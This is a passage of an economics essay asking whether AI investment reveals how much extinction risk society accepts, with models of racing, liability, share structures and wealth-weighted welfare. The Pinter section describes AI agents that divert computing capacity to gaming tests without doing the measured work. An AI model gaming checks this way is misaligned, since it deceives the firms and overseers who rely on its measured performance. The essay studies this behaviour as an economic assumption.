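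The choice also doesn't show how many such projects the investor would tolerate. Suppose 10 million people each fund one. The total risk of extinction is then 1%, so each investor takes an expected loss of 100,000 dollars for a profit of one dollar. All 10 million would vote to ban every project, including their own. But if the vote failed, each would go ahead, because dropping a single project would reduce their expected loss by only one cent.

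Even the one cent is often too high. If someone else would have funded the project anyway, the investor's decision adds no risk. A person who buys existing shares pays the previous owner, not the company. The purchase may push up the share price slightly and so help the company raise money later, but it barely affects the company's plans.

The Australian Treasury lecture describes human survival as a global public good. Everyone benefits when one country reduces the risk, so each country is tempted to leave the cost to others. Companies similarly profit from building dangerous capabilities, while much of the benefit of their safety work goes to rivals and future generations. Low spending on safety is therefore weak evidence that people value it little.

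### Owners who take the risk as given

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which investors understand the danger but ignore their own contribution to it. Firms hand their computing capacity over to AI agents. Each agent values its firm's profit, but also an unauthorised task, such as scoring well on tests without doing the work the tests are meant to measure. Pinter calls the capacity agents use for this task "diversion".

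Diversion produces nothing useful, and it raises the probability of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income. If total diversion is $X$, the probability is

$$q=1-e^{-\xi X},$$

where $\xi$ measures how dangerous diversion is. Owners foresee what their own agents will do, and they allow for the disaster when they value future profits. But each firm is too small to affect $X$ noticeably, so its owner treats $q$ as fixed.

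This creates three gaps between an owner's return and society's return:

- **Wages.** When all firms expand, they bid up wages. Useful AI work needs human workers alongside it, so it becomes less profitable, and agents divert more capacity.
- **Direct risk.** Extra diversion makes the disaster more likely, which harms everyone.
- **Incentives.** A likelier disaster lowers the profit that firms can expect to keep, but agents value their test scores as much as before. They therefore divert even more.

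In Pinter's numerical example, firms choose to install 1 unit of capacity. At that point, society loses 0.200 in utility per unit from a little more capacity and gains only 0.141. Welfare would be highest at about 0.86 units, so society would gain if all firms cut their capacity by 14%.

Heavy investment in this economy would not show that the owners think a disaster is unlikely, or that they would not mind one. They have a $\gamma$ of 1, so a disaster that halved their income would halve their dividends but double the value to them of each unit they received. These effects cancel, so for a given level of output the present value of dividends does not depend on the disaster's probability or severity. The risk affects investment only by changing how the AI agents behave.

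With two industries, the market can invest too little in AI. Suppose one industry makes software, the other makes consumer devices, and people buy products that combine the two. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software then rises, so useful work in that industry becomes more valuable and its agents divert less.

In Pinter's example with two industries, agents divert 61% of capacity in one industry and 0.25% in the other. Expanding the low-diversion industry reduces total diversion and raises welfare, so taxing its capacity would do harm, while taxing the other industry's capacity would help. Pinter also tried 27 combinations of the agents' rewards. Expanding the low-diversion industry raised welfare in 25 of them but reduced total diversion in only 14. In the other 11 where welfare rose, the economic benefit outweighed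 the extra risk. The result disappears if buyers can easily substitute one industry's product for the other's.

If firms hire their workers before the agents allocate capacity, the gap that involves wages vanishes, but the two that involve risk remain. Their size in practice is unknown. Pinter asked four large language models for plausible values, and their central answers implied fairly little diversion and only a small additional effect from the shared risk. The disaster in the model leaves survivors with part of their income, so these estimates do not apply to extinction.

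### Racing for a prize that is bad on average

Unlike the small owners in Pinter's model, the leading AI companies are large enough to take their rivals into account, and competition can lead them to invest in something they would all prefer to stop.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but they still race in larger markets, where they expect achieving AGI to make them worse off.

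An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 300, including those that stayed out of the race. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 100. Even a firm certain to win would expect $0.6\times100-0.4\times300=-60$, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI.

Now suppose four rivals will race whatever the firm does. If the firm stays out, it expects to lose 120. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects $12-120=-108$. Joining is better, and would still be better if the firm's entry raised the probability of catastrophe by less than 3.75 percentage points. Someone who saw all five firms spending heavily might conclude that they found a 40% risk acceptable, even though each would pay up to 108 to have the race called off.

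Dziuda gave the same reasoning to UChicago Harris (2026), saying that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The article adds that this could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions. A rule that slows every firm removes the pressure to keep up, so a company can sincerely want the rule and still refuse to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds a similar position in the document that the AI company Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow its most advanced work only as part of an industry-wide effort.

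The amount invested is also a poor guide to the amount of risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but can make it safer or more dangerous, depending on the size of the market. With few competitors, firms may spend enough of the extra money on safety to reduce the risk.

Races can also hide differences between investors. Polborn (2025) analyses a contest like the one between the American and German nuclear programmes in the Second World War. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of dangerous activity, even if some want the prize much more than others. Only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible, so an economist who inferred an average tolerance from the players' behaviour would be measuring an extreme. Polborn finds that additional players reduce recklessness, whereas in the later model with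 Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda a more fragmented industry is more dangerous. The effect of the number of competitors therefore depends on the model.

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, finds that firms facing a shared catastrophic risk may invest and deploy even when the expected value is negative, and that a greater risk does not stop them. The race ends only if each firm would itself bear enough of the loss. Caution can be just as misleading about how much risk firms accept, because a firm that waits may be letting others take the risk first. According to Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, competition can cause firms to deploy AI too early, but it can also cause them to hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

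### Saving to avoid being left behind

Households can face a similar problem. In Maresca's 2025 model, households compete to build wealth because it will determine their share of AI labour once AI replaces human workers. But the households are identical, so they all increase their saving by the same amount and none gets a larger share.

Maresca compares this with an economy in which each household receives the same share of AI labour regardless of wealth. Everything else is the same, including people's beliefs about when AI will arrive and their $\gamma$ of 1.

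| | Equal shares of AI labour | Shares in proportion to wealth |
|---|---|---|
| One-year interest rate, later AI arrival | 3.05% | 9.85% |
| One-year interest rate, earlier AI arrival | 3.07% | 16.34% |
| Initial saving, as a share of output | below zero | about 80% |

If everyone receives an equal share of AI labour, people expect to be rich soon, so at first they consume more than the economy produces. If shares are proportional to wealth, they save about four-fifths of output. Interest rates rise in this case because only productive capital brings a claim on AI labour, and lenders want compensation for the claim they could have had by buying capital.

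The households would all be better off if they could agree to save less. Their investment is therefore partly defensive and is not a sign of enthusiasm for AI. Maresca acknowledges that the saving rates are extreme and that real-world obstacles would probably reduce them. The model also leaves out catastrophe, so it cannot be used to predict how people would save if they feared extinction. But the defensive motive applies even to someone who would vote to stop AI because it will destroy their wages, since they have a good reason to own some of it if they lose the vote.

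### Who decides how much to invest?

So far, we have assumed that each investor spends their own money. In practice, a few companies account for a very large part of AI investment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over 210 billion dollars on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend 720 to 740 billion dollars over the full year, nearly three times as much as two years before, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Some of this, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, has little to do with AI.

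These totals depend on many things besides attitudes to risk. In October 2026, for example, Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because suppliers delivered computing capacity late. High company valuations are mostly evidence about expected profits. In 2025, investors valued three leading AI companies at roughly 30 to 800 times their annual revenue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes from this that investors expected a very large market.

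Executives decide on this spending, and their shareholders have limited liability. A shareholder can lose no more than they paid for their shares, however much damage the company does. Suppose a company worth 100 billion dollars has a project with a 99% chance of earning 10 billion and a 1% chance of an accident that costs other people 5 trillion.

For society, the project has an expected value of $9.9-50=-40.1$ billion dollars. If the accident happens, the courts can take everything the company owns, but the victims bear the rest of the loss. Shareholders therefore expect to gain $9.9-1=8.9$ billion. Their calculation would be the same if the accident cost 50 trillion, so their support for the project doesn't show how far they think the damage would exceed the company's value.

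Unlimited liability would correct this for accidents that leave survivors, if the shareholders were rich enough to pay. It would do nothing about extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. A government would have to charge a firm in advance to make it bear part of that loss, as Tan proposes.

Many people also own shares in AI companies through funds, whose managers decide which shares to buy and usually how to vote them. A fund that tracks the whole market buys shares in AI companies in proportion to the companies' value, so a person whose pension is in such a fund owns them without deciding anything about AI.

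Managers who choose their own stocks have more freedom, but they also have to keep their clients. Suppose AI companies make up 30% of the market and gain 50% while all other stocks stay flat. The market rises by 15%, and a manager who avoided AI gains nothing and may lose clients. If AI instead causes extinction, no clients are left to reward the manager for avoiding AI stocks, so a manager could be very worried about AI and still buy them.

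### Votes that do not follow wealth

Founders often have far more control than their share of a company's value would suggest. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Such structures usually let a small group keep most of the votes while selling much of the company.

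Anthropic's October 2026 filing contains an unusually clear example of voting power exceeding ownership. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide but no right to any profit. Each co-founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Since 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic, the total is roughly 17 billion, and the seven co-founders together own about 10%.

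Their special share thus makes their percentage of the vote about five times their percentage of the company's value. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them together with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote. If most of them cannot agree on how to use the special share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The special share lapses once the number of co-founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

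The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the co-founders, elects a majority of the board. Its share also has no right to profits. But Mowshowitz concludes that the co-founders will largely run the company and that, together with employees, they can overrule the trust. Amazon and Google hold stock that normally has no votes.

The people with the most say over how much risk Anthropic takes have power that does not depend on how much of the company they own. Weighting investors by wealth would therefore misrepresent whose judgement the company's spending reflects. It could overstate or understate the risk tolerance behind that spending, because founders and trustees may be more or less cautious than the other shareholders.

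In its filing, Anthropic warned buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. They still paid a record 81.3 billion dollars for the shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the offering for ordinary individual investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). The buyers evidently thought the shares were worth the price, but the purchase does not show that they thought the danger was worth it, because no single buyer could have changed what Anthropic did by staying away.

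### Investors who can change the risk

Some investors can influence what an AI company does. A founder can change its plans, a large funder can withhold money, and shareholders can sometimes outvote management. Their choices should reveal more about how much risk they accept than the choices of someone who buys a few shares.

Investment decisions mainly reveal the investor's own interests. Suppose a founder could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points by closing the company. If each life is valued at $10 million, staying open costs the founder an expected $10,000 and Americans as a whole $3.3 trillion. A selfish founder with $1 billion at stake would stay open even if they valued their own life at a hundred times that figure. We can't infer from this decision what the other 330 million people would accept.

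A founder who cares about everyone might also keep their company open, believing that closing would give the lead to a more careless rival. They would then be investing because they think it makes extinction less likely, not because they tolerate more risk. An outsider who sees only their spending cannot tell these two founders apart.

Refusing to invest can be more revealing than investing. If someone turns down the one-dollar profit from the project described earlier, concern for their own life cannot explain the refusal, because their own expected loss is only a cent. They must care about other people or dislike taking part in something dangerous. Many people who share those feelings will invest anyway if they think refusing would achieve nothing.

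A boycott of the stock market, like market prices, gives more influence to people who are rich and tolerant of risk. In the hundred-person economy, where the ten rich people have a $\gamma$ of 2 and the other ninety have a $\gamma$ of 8, stocks must offer an excess return of 6.8% to attract enough buyers. If one of the ten refused to own any stock, the required return would rise to about 7.4%, which would make some projects too expensive to fund. The same increase would require 44 of the ninety to refuse. A boycott of only AI companies would probably affect those companies' costs less, because other investors could sell different stocks to buy the ones the boycotters gave up.

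A binding shareholder vote comes closer to showing how much total risk people would accept. Suppose one company proposes carrying out all 10 million of the earlier projects, for a total profit of 10 million dollars and a 1% risk of extinction. A shareholder who owns 1% of the company would gain 100,000 dollars and bear an expected loss of the same amount, so they would be indifferent. Someone with 10% would gain a million dollars and vote in favour. People who own no shares would bear the same risk but receive no profit and have no vote.

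## Does weighting by wealth raise or lower the accepted risk?

Rich people who own more of a risky AI project gain more from it, which raises the extinction risk they will accept, but they also lose a life with higher consumption if they die, which lowers it. Whether market weights overstate a society's tolerance for this risk depends on which effect is stronger. The figures below for the hundred-person economy illustrate these effects and are not estimates.

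### How much risk is growth worth?

In the simplest version of Jones's model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year that it runs, with a 1% annual chance of extinction. Society chooses how long to run it and then keeps the higher consumption for good. Writing $g$ for the growth rate and $\delta$ for the annual risk, running AI a little longer adds $g$ to consumption, as a fraction of its current level. It also puts lives at risk, at a cost of $\delta$ times the value-of-life ratio $v$. Society should therefore stop when

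$$v(c)=\frac{g}{\delta},\qquad\text{where}\qquad v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}=\bar u\,c^{\gamma-1}-\frac{1}{\gamma-1}.$$

When $\gamma$ is 1, $v$ is $\bar u+\log c$. Jones sets today's consumption to 1 and today's $v$ to 6, so with these growth and risk figures, AI should run until $v$ reaches 10.

| $\gamma$ | Years of running AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
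| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, whichever of these values $\gamma$ takes. The expected loss in the first year would be $2\%\times6=12\%$ of consumption, which is more than the 10% gain.

A more detailed version of the model replaces the annual risk with a single risk at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest risk of extinction at which adopting AI would still raise welfare.

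| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When $\gamma$ is 2, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption adds little. Someone whose utility is 6 today can never get above 7. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise find that a planner with a $\gamma$ above 1 would tolerate very little extinction risk, however fast the economy grew.

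Longer lives have no such ceiling. As Jones puts it, a lower death rate is "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both affect life expectancy.

Everyone in Jones's model is alike, so the number of people cancels out of the calculation and weighting them differently would change nothing. Wealth weighting can change the accepted risk only in a model where people's thresholds differ.

### From individual thresholds to a society's

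Since death has a utility of zero, a person's accepted-risk threshold is the probability $p$ at which $(1-p)\,u(\text{after})=u(\text{before})$:

$$p_i=1-\frac{u_i(\text{before})}{u_i(\text{after})}.$$

It helps to measure the gain in utility in years of current consumption, the same unit as $v$. If consumption is multiplied by $k$, the gain and the threshold are

$$G=\frac{1-k^{1-\gamma}}{\gamma-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_i=\frac{G}{v+G},$$

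with $G=\log k$ when $\gamma$ is 1. A higher $v$ lowers the threshold, and so does a higher $\gamma$, because it shrinks the value of a given rise in consumption.

For a welfare function with weight $\lambda_i$ on each person's utility, the threshold is the $p$ at which $(1-p)\sum_i\lambda_iu_i(\text{after})=\sum_i\lambda_iu_i(\text{before})$. Rearranging gives

$$p=\sum_i\omega_i\,p_i,\qquad \omega_i=\frac{\lambda_i\,u_i(\text{after})}{\sum_j\lambda_j\,u_j(\text{after})}.$$

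A society's threshold is therefore an average of its members' thresholds. Replacing equal weights with market weights moves this average towards the thresholds of the rich, as long as an extra unit of consumption adds less to a rich person's utility than to a poor person's. In the hundred-person economy, market weights raise the accepted risk if the ten rich people would accept more risk than the other ninety, and lower it if they would accept less. If both groups have the same threshold, changing the weights doesn't affect the accepted risk.

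"Before" here means "without AI", and consumption would change without AI too. Suppose AI doubles everyone's consumption, but it would have risen by half anyway. With a $\gamma$ of 2 and the utility function used in the next example, the ninety's threshold falls from 16.7% to 5.6%, and the ten's from 1.3% to 0.4%. An online extension of Jones's model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, finds a similar effect. Allowing for 2% growth without AI cuts the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another, never running it becomes best.

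The alternative to AI may also carry risks, which would have the opposite effect. If stopping AI left a 1% chance of extinction from something else, everyone's threshold would rise by up to one percentage point. That would nearly double the ten's threshold of 1.3% but hardly change the ninety's.

### The rich have more to lose

Suppose everyone in the hundred-person economy has the utility function

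$$u(c)=7-\frac1c,$$

which has a $\gamma$ of 2 and gives a person with average consumption Jones's $v$ of 6. For this function $v=7c-1$. Each of the ninety has a $v$ of 2.5, while each of the ten has a $v$ of 37.5.

If AI doubles everyone's consumption, the utility of each of the ninety rises from 5 to 6, so they would accept a risk of up to $1-5/6$, or 16.7%. The utility of each of the ten rises only from 6.82 to 6.91, so they would accept at most 1.3%. The rich accept less risk because they already have nearly all the utility that consumption can provide, and AI would add little to what they stand to lose. They are not more averse to risk, since everyone has the same $\gamma$.

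The threshold for the whole society is 14.9% with equal weights and 2.2% with market weights, so weighting by wealth makes society look much less tolerant of extinction risk. Modelling the economy as one person with average consumption would give 7.7%.

Market weights have such a large effect because they convert utility into money. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility, so their weighted utility is $u/u'$, the amount of consumption that a year of their life is worth to them. This is 1.25 for each of the ninety poor people and 206.25 for each of the ten rich people, so one rich life counts as much as 165 poor lives.

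Real valuations have the same property, though to a smaller degree. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* puts the average value of a life at 107,000 dollars in the poorest group of countries and 6.4 million in the richest, 60 times as much. Weighting countries by population lowered the OECD's global figure in *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* from 5.5 million dollars to 2.7 million, because the average person in the world lives in a poorer country than the average person in the studies the OECD used.

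The idea that wealth makes people more protective of their lives also appears in models of economic growth. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a planner who can sacrifice consumption to make dangerous technology safer. Giving up 1% of consumption lowers utility in proportion to $c\times c^{-\gamma}$, while cutting the annual risk by 1% brings a benefit in proportion to that risk times the value of civilization's future. When $\gamma$ is above 1, growth reduces the utility lost from giving up 1% of consumption and makes the future more valuable.

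At first, the planner spends nothing on safety and the risk rises as technology advances. Later, the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption to reduce the risk, and it falls. In a simulation with a $\gamma$ of 1.5 and a current annual risk of 0.1%, the risk begins to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of never destroying itself. With a $\gamma$ of 1 or less, the risk doesn't fall fast enough and catastrophe is eventually certain.

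Their planner acts for a society that becomes richer over time, so the model doesn't directly compare rich and poor people living at the same time. But the same reasoning applies to them if they share a utility function. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that some technological growth usually reduces total risk, because it brings forward safer technology and the wealth to pay for safety. Up to that amount of growth, society doesn't have to choose between consumption and survival, so it doesn't need an accepted-risk threshold.

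### Does the value of life really rise that fast?

The gap between 14.9% and 2.2% depends on how steeply $v$ rises with consumption, and the utility function implies a steep rise. If consumption rises by 1%, the value of a year of life, $u/u'$, rises by $\gamma+1/v$ percent, which economists call its income elasticity. This elasticity averages about 2.1 between the ninety and the ten. With average consumption of 40,000 dollars, a year of life would be worth 50,000 dollars to one of the ninety and 8.25 million to one of the ten, which is hard to believe.

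Estimates from actual choices and surveys are much lower. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* puts the elasticity at 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 in other countries. In *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, Hammitt and Robinson (2011) cite evidence for elasticities above 1 from long-term economic growth and from comparisons between countries and income groups. But they warn that applying high elasticities to poor populations can imply that people value their lives at less than their future earnings, which contradicts the theory.

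The value-of-life ratio $v$ rises with income only if the elasticity exceeds 1. If the elasticity is 1, the richer ten and the other ninety both have a $v$ of 6 and accept a 7.7% risk for a doubling of consumption, so wealth weighting has no effect. If the elasticity is 0.6, $v$ is 3.0 for the ten and 7.9 for the ninety. The ten would accept a 14.1% risk and the ninety 5.9%, so market weights would overstate society's tolerance of risk.

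An elasticity of 1 or less is impossible if everyone has the same utility function with a $\gamma$ of 2. Either people's utility functions must differ, for example in how much they value being alive apart from consumption, or $\gamma$ must be lower than most economists assume. The low American estimates may also be partly due to comparing people with different incomes, who differ in health, age and attitudes to danger as well. Evidence from long-term growth comes closer to showing what happens when the same society becomes richer.

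### Who receives the gains

So far we have assumed that AI doubles everyone's consumption, but most economists who expect transformative AI also expect it to change how income is divided. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys policies for softening an expected fall in labour's share of income and a surge in inequality.

Suppose everyone again has the utility function $7-1/c$. AI multiplies the ten's consumption by 10, while the ninety lose 10% of theirs because their wages fall. Total consumption rises from 100 to 590.5. With equal weights, society should reject AI even if it carried no risk of extinction, because the ninety lose more utility than the ten gain. With market weights, society should accept a risk of up to 2.0%.

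The ninety lose only 4.5 units of consumption in total, while the ten gain 495, so a small transfer would reverse the result. If the ten gave up a tenth of their gains, which they would barely notice, the ninety could have twice their original consumption. The threshold would then be 15.0% with equal weights and 3.2% with market weights, so market weights would understate society's tolerance instead of overstating it.

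The two sets of weights give the same answer when AI raises the ninety's consumption by about 6%, because each group would then accept a risk of 2.3%. If the ninety gain more, market weights make society look too cautious, even though the ten become ten times richer.

Longer lives can be shared or withheld in the same way. Suppose that AI doubles everyone's consumption and halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. With Jones's 1% annual discount rate for impatience, the lower death rate raises discounted life expectancy by a third. That alone would justify both rich and poor people in accepting a 25% risk of extinction.

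| What AI provides | Each of the ten | Each of the ninety | Equal weights | Market weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double consumption for everyone | 1.3% | 16.7% | 14.9% | 2.2% |
| The same, and longer lives for everyone | 26.0% | 37.5% | 36.2% | 26.7% |
| The same, but longer lives only for the ten | 26.0% | 16.7% | 18.0% | 25.6% |

The ten gain little from more consumption, but relative to the life they have, they value a longer life as much as anyone else does. Market weights therefore still understate society's tolerance if everyone can afford the treatments, though by a much smaller factor than before, and overstate it if only the ten can afford them.

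These thresholds also depend heavily on the discount rate. Jones finds that, when AI brings infinite consumption and $\gamma$ is 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same. If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate instead raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Disagreement about whose lives AI will extend could therefore matter more than any disagreement about who will get the money.

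### What people with different incomes think

Surveys suggest that richer people expect to gain more from AI. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults about AI between 31 March and 2 April. Among those with family incomes of at least 100,000 dollars, 44% expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 25% of those with incomes below 50,000. The figures for its effect on society were almost the same, at 44% and 24%.

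The groups differed less in how much they worried about extinction. In the lower-income group, 49% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 43% in the higher-income group. With only a few hundred people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of six percentage points, but not one of twenty.

An older survey found a similar divide. According to GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, 59% of people with household incomes above $100,000 supported developing AI, compared with 33% of those with incomes below $30,000. GovAI suggests that people whose jobs are easier to automate may be less enthusiastic.

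In the surveys, poorer people were less keen on AI than richer people. One would expect the opposite if they accepted more risk because they had more to gain, as in the example where everyone's consumption doubles. But poorer people may well accept more risk for the same gain and expect a much smaller gain, so the surveys don't refute the reasoning about the value of life. They do suggest that the distribution of gains affects people's actual views more strongly than the value of life does. Neither survey asked what probability of extinction people would accept, so they don't show whose threshold is higher.

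### When the rich are less averse to risk

The usual reason for thinking that markets overstate tolerance is that the rich have a lower $\gamma$. For extinction risk, the effect of $\gamma$ on tolerance depends on how large the gains are.

If consumption doubles, one of the ten, with a $v$ of 37.5, would accept a 1.3% risk with a $\gamma$ of 2 and a 1.8% risk with a $\gamma$ of 1. If it rises a hundredfold, they would accept 2.6% with a $\gamma$ of 2 and 10.9% with a $\gamma$ of 1. $\gamma$ hardly matters for small gains, because the threshold is close to the percentage gain divided by $v$. It matters a great deal for enormous gains, because a person with a $\gamma$ of 1 keeps benefiting from extra consumption long after a person with a $\gamma$ of 2 has almost reached the upper limit of their utility.

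For any $\gamma$ above 1, even infinite consumption cannot justify a risk higher than

$$\frac{1}{1+(\gamma-1)\,v}.$$

Someone with a low $\gamma$ may therefore still not tolerate extinction risk if their $v$ is high. The next table compares thresholds for a doubling of consumption in an economy where everyone has a $\gamma$ of 2 and one where the ninety have a $\gamma$ of 8.

| Value-of-life ratio | Each of the ten, $\gamma=2$ | Each of the ninety, $\gamma=2$ | Each of the ninety, $\gamma=8$ |
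|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 for the ten, 2.5 for the ninety | 1.3% | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| 6 for everyone | 7.7% | 7.7% | 2.3% |

In the first row, the ninety would accept more risk of extinction than the ten even if the ninety were four times as risk-averse. The ten could therefore be much bolder investors and still be less willing to risk their lives. In the second row, where everyone has the same $v$, an economist could correctly infer from the ten's bolder investing that they were also more willing to risk their lives.

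Americans who are more willing to take risks also tend to be more supportive of AI development. For *Support for AI Development*, the sociologist Jason Jones (2024) has surveyed 11 Americans every day since April 2024. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and their agreement, on a seven-point scale, that they supported further development of AI. Each extra point on the risk scale was associated with 0.2 points more support, so a person who answered 8 was typically 1.2 points more supportive than one who answered 2.

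This relationship is strong for an opinion survey, but its cause is unclear. People who like taking risks may accept more danger in return for AI's benefits, or they may think AI is less dangerous. The risk question is also about life in general, so it measures something broader than $\gamma$. Since the link between risk tolerance and wealth appears to be weak across most of the population, we can infer little from this relationship about how rich and poor people differ.

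### Risks that people cannot trade

Applying a $\gamma$ inferred from prices to a risk that nobody can trade creates a separate problem. In the economy where the ten have a $\gamma$ of 2 and the ninety a $\gamma$ of 8, the market's $\gamma$ is 3.02 because the ten take on most of the risk. If people cannot pass risk to one another, the more cautious ninety have to bear their full share.

To see how much this matters, suppose that everyone's consumption changes by the same small random percentage, with an average of zero and a variance of $s^2$. Person $i$'s expected utility falls by approximately

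$$\tfrac12\,\gamma_i\,s^2\,u_i'(c_i)\,c_i.$$

Multiplying by the market weight, $1/u_i'(c_i)$, cancels the marginal utility, so the total loss is $\tfrac12s^2\sum_i\gamma_ic_i$. If everyone instead gave up a fraction $\theta$ of their consumption for certain, the loss with the same weights would be $\theta\sum_ic_i$. Setting the two equal gives

$$\theta=\tfrac12\,s^2\sum_i\frac{c_i}{x}\,\gamma_i,$$

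where $x$ is total consumption. A single person with risk aversion $\gamma$ would give up $\tfrac12\gamma s^2$. The welfare function's relative risk aversion is therefore the consumption-weighted arithmetic mean of individual $\gamma$s, which is $0.55\times2+0.45\times8=4.7$, not the harmonic mean of 3.02.

If the standard deviation of the risk is 10%, it would be worth giving up 2.35% of consumption to avoid it, but an economist using the market's $\gamma$ would say 1.51%. Both figures use market weights, so the error doesn't come from counting people equally. The correct $\gamma$ is an arithmetic mean and the market's is a harmonic mean with the same weights, so the market's is never higher. If the ten had a $\gamma$ of 8 and the ninety a $\gamma$ of 2, the correct $\gamma$ would be 5.3, and the one inferred from prices would be 3.40.

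Counting everyone equally could raise the figure further. If utility is scaled so that a 1% rise in consumption adds the same amount for everyone, the equal-weight welfare function has a risk aversion of 7.4, the unweighted arithmetic mean across people. On other scales it could be higher or lower, given the problems described earlier with comparing people who have different $\gamma$s.

For a disaster, the difference is much larger. Suppose total consumption halves for a year. If people have shared the risk efficiently, the ten lose 70% of their consumption and the ninety lose 26%. With market weights and losses valued at today's marginal utilities, the disaster is as bad as losing 1.7 years of total consumption. If everyone loses half instead, it is as bad as losing 8.7 years. Removing a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster would be worth about 0.2% of consumption in the first case and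 0.9% in the second.

Most people cannot insure themselves against being displaced by AI, which is also why the household in Chen's model would rather block it. Real losses might be shared even less equally than in this example, because people who depend on wages could lose more than half while owners of AI companies became richer.

Extinction is the extreme case because people who tolerate more risk cannot take on the risk of death for those who tolerate less. With market weights, the threshold for a small percentage gain to everyone is that gain divided by the consumption-weighted average of $v$. In the economy where everyone has the utility function $7-1/c$, this average is $0.55\times37.5+0.45\times2.5=21.75$, while a person with average consumption has a $v$ of only 6. Treating the economy as a single average person would therefore exaggerate the market-weighted tolerance of extinction,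 even if everyone had the same $\gamma$.

### How widely would the gains have to be shared?

Wealth weighting exaggerates tolerance when the rich would personally accept more risk of extinction than other people. The table assumes that AI raises total consumption tenfold and that the ten have a $\gamma$ of 2 throughout. It shows the share of the gains that the ninety would have to receive for both groups to have the same threshold. Market weights overstate society's tolerance below that share and understate it above.

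| Income elasticity of the value of life | Ninety's $\gamma$ is 2 | Ninety's $\gamma$ is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.1, as $u=7-1/c$ implies | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 45% | 99% |
| 0.6, as in American estimates | 96% | over 99% |

With the utility function that gave thresholds of 14.9% and 2.2%, the claim that weighting by wealth biases the result towards tolerance is nearly always wrong. The ninety need only a very small share of the gains to be more willing than the ten to risk extinction, and making the ninety far more risk-averse hardly changes this.

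If the elasticity were 1 and everyone had the same $\gamma$, the ninety would have to receive 45% of the gains, their current share of consumption, for the claim to fail. They would probably get less if AI reduced the value of their work and governments redistributed little of the proceeds, so the claim would hold. If the ninety were more risk-averse, or if the elasticity were as low as in the American estimates, the claim would hold under almost any plausible division of the gains.

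Most estimates of the elasticity are close to 1 or below it, so market weights more likely overstate the accepted risk than understate it if the gains from AI go mainly to people who are already rich. The main reason for doubt is the evidence from long-term growth, because an elasticity well above 1 would reverse the result unless almost no one else shared in the gains.

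## Should public decisions use market weights or equal weights?

When governments add up costs and benefits in money, they use something very close to market weights. Adding up money and using market weights both count an extra unit of consumption the same whoever receives it, while equal weights count it for more when it goes to someone poor.

Whether market weights or equal weights give the safer answer depends on who gains from AI, so a government has to choose between them based on reasons for counting people one way or the other. When AI doubled everyone's consumption in the hundred-person economy, society would accept a 2.2% risk of extinction with market weights and 14.9% with equal weights. When only the rich gained, equal weights gave the lower figure.

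### The case for adding up money

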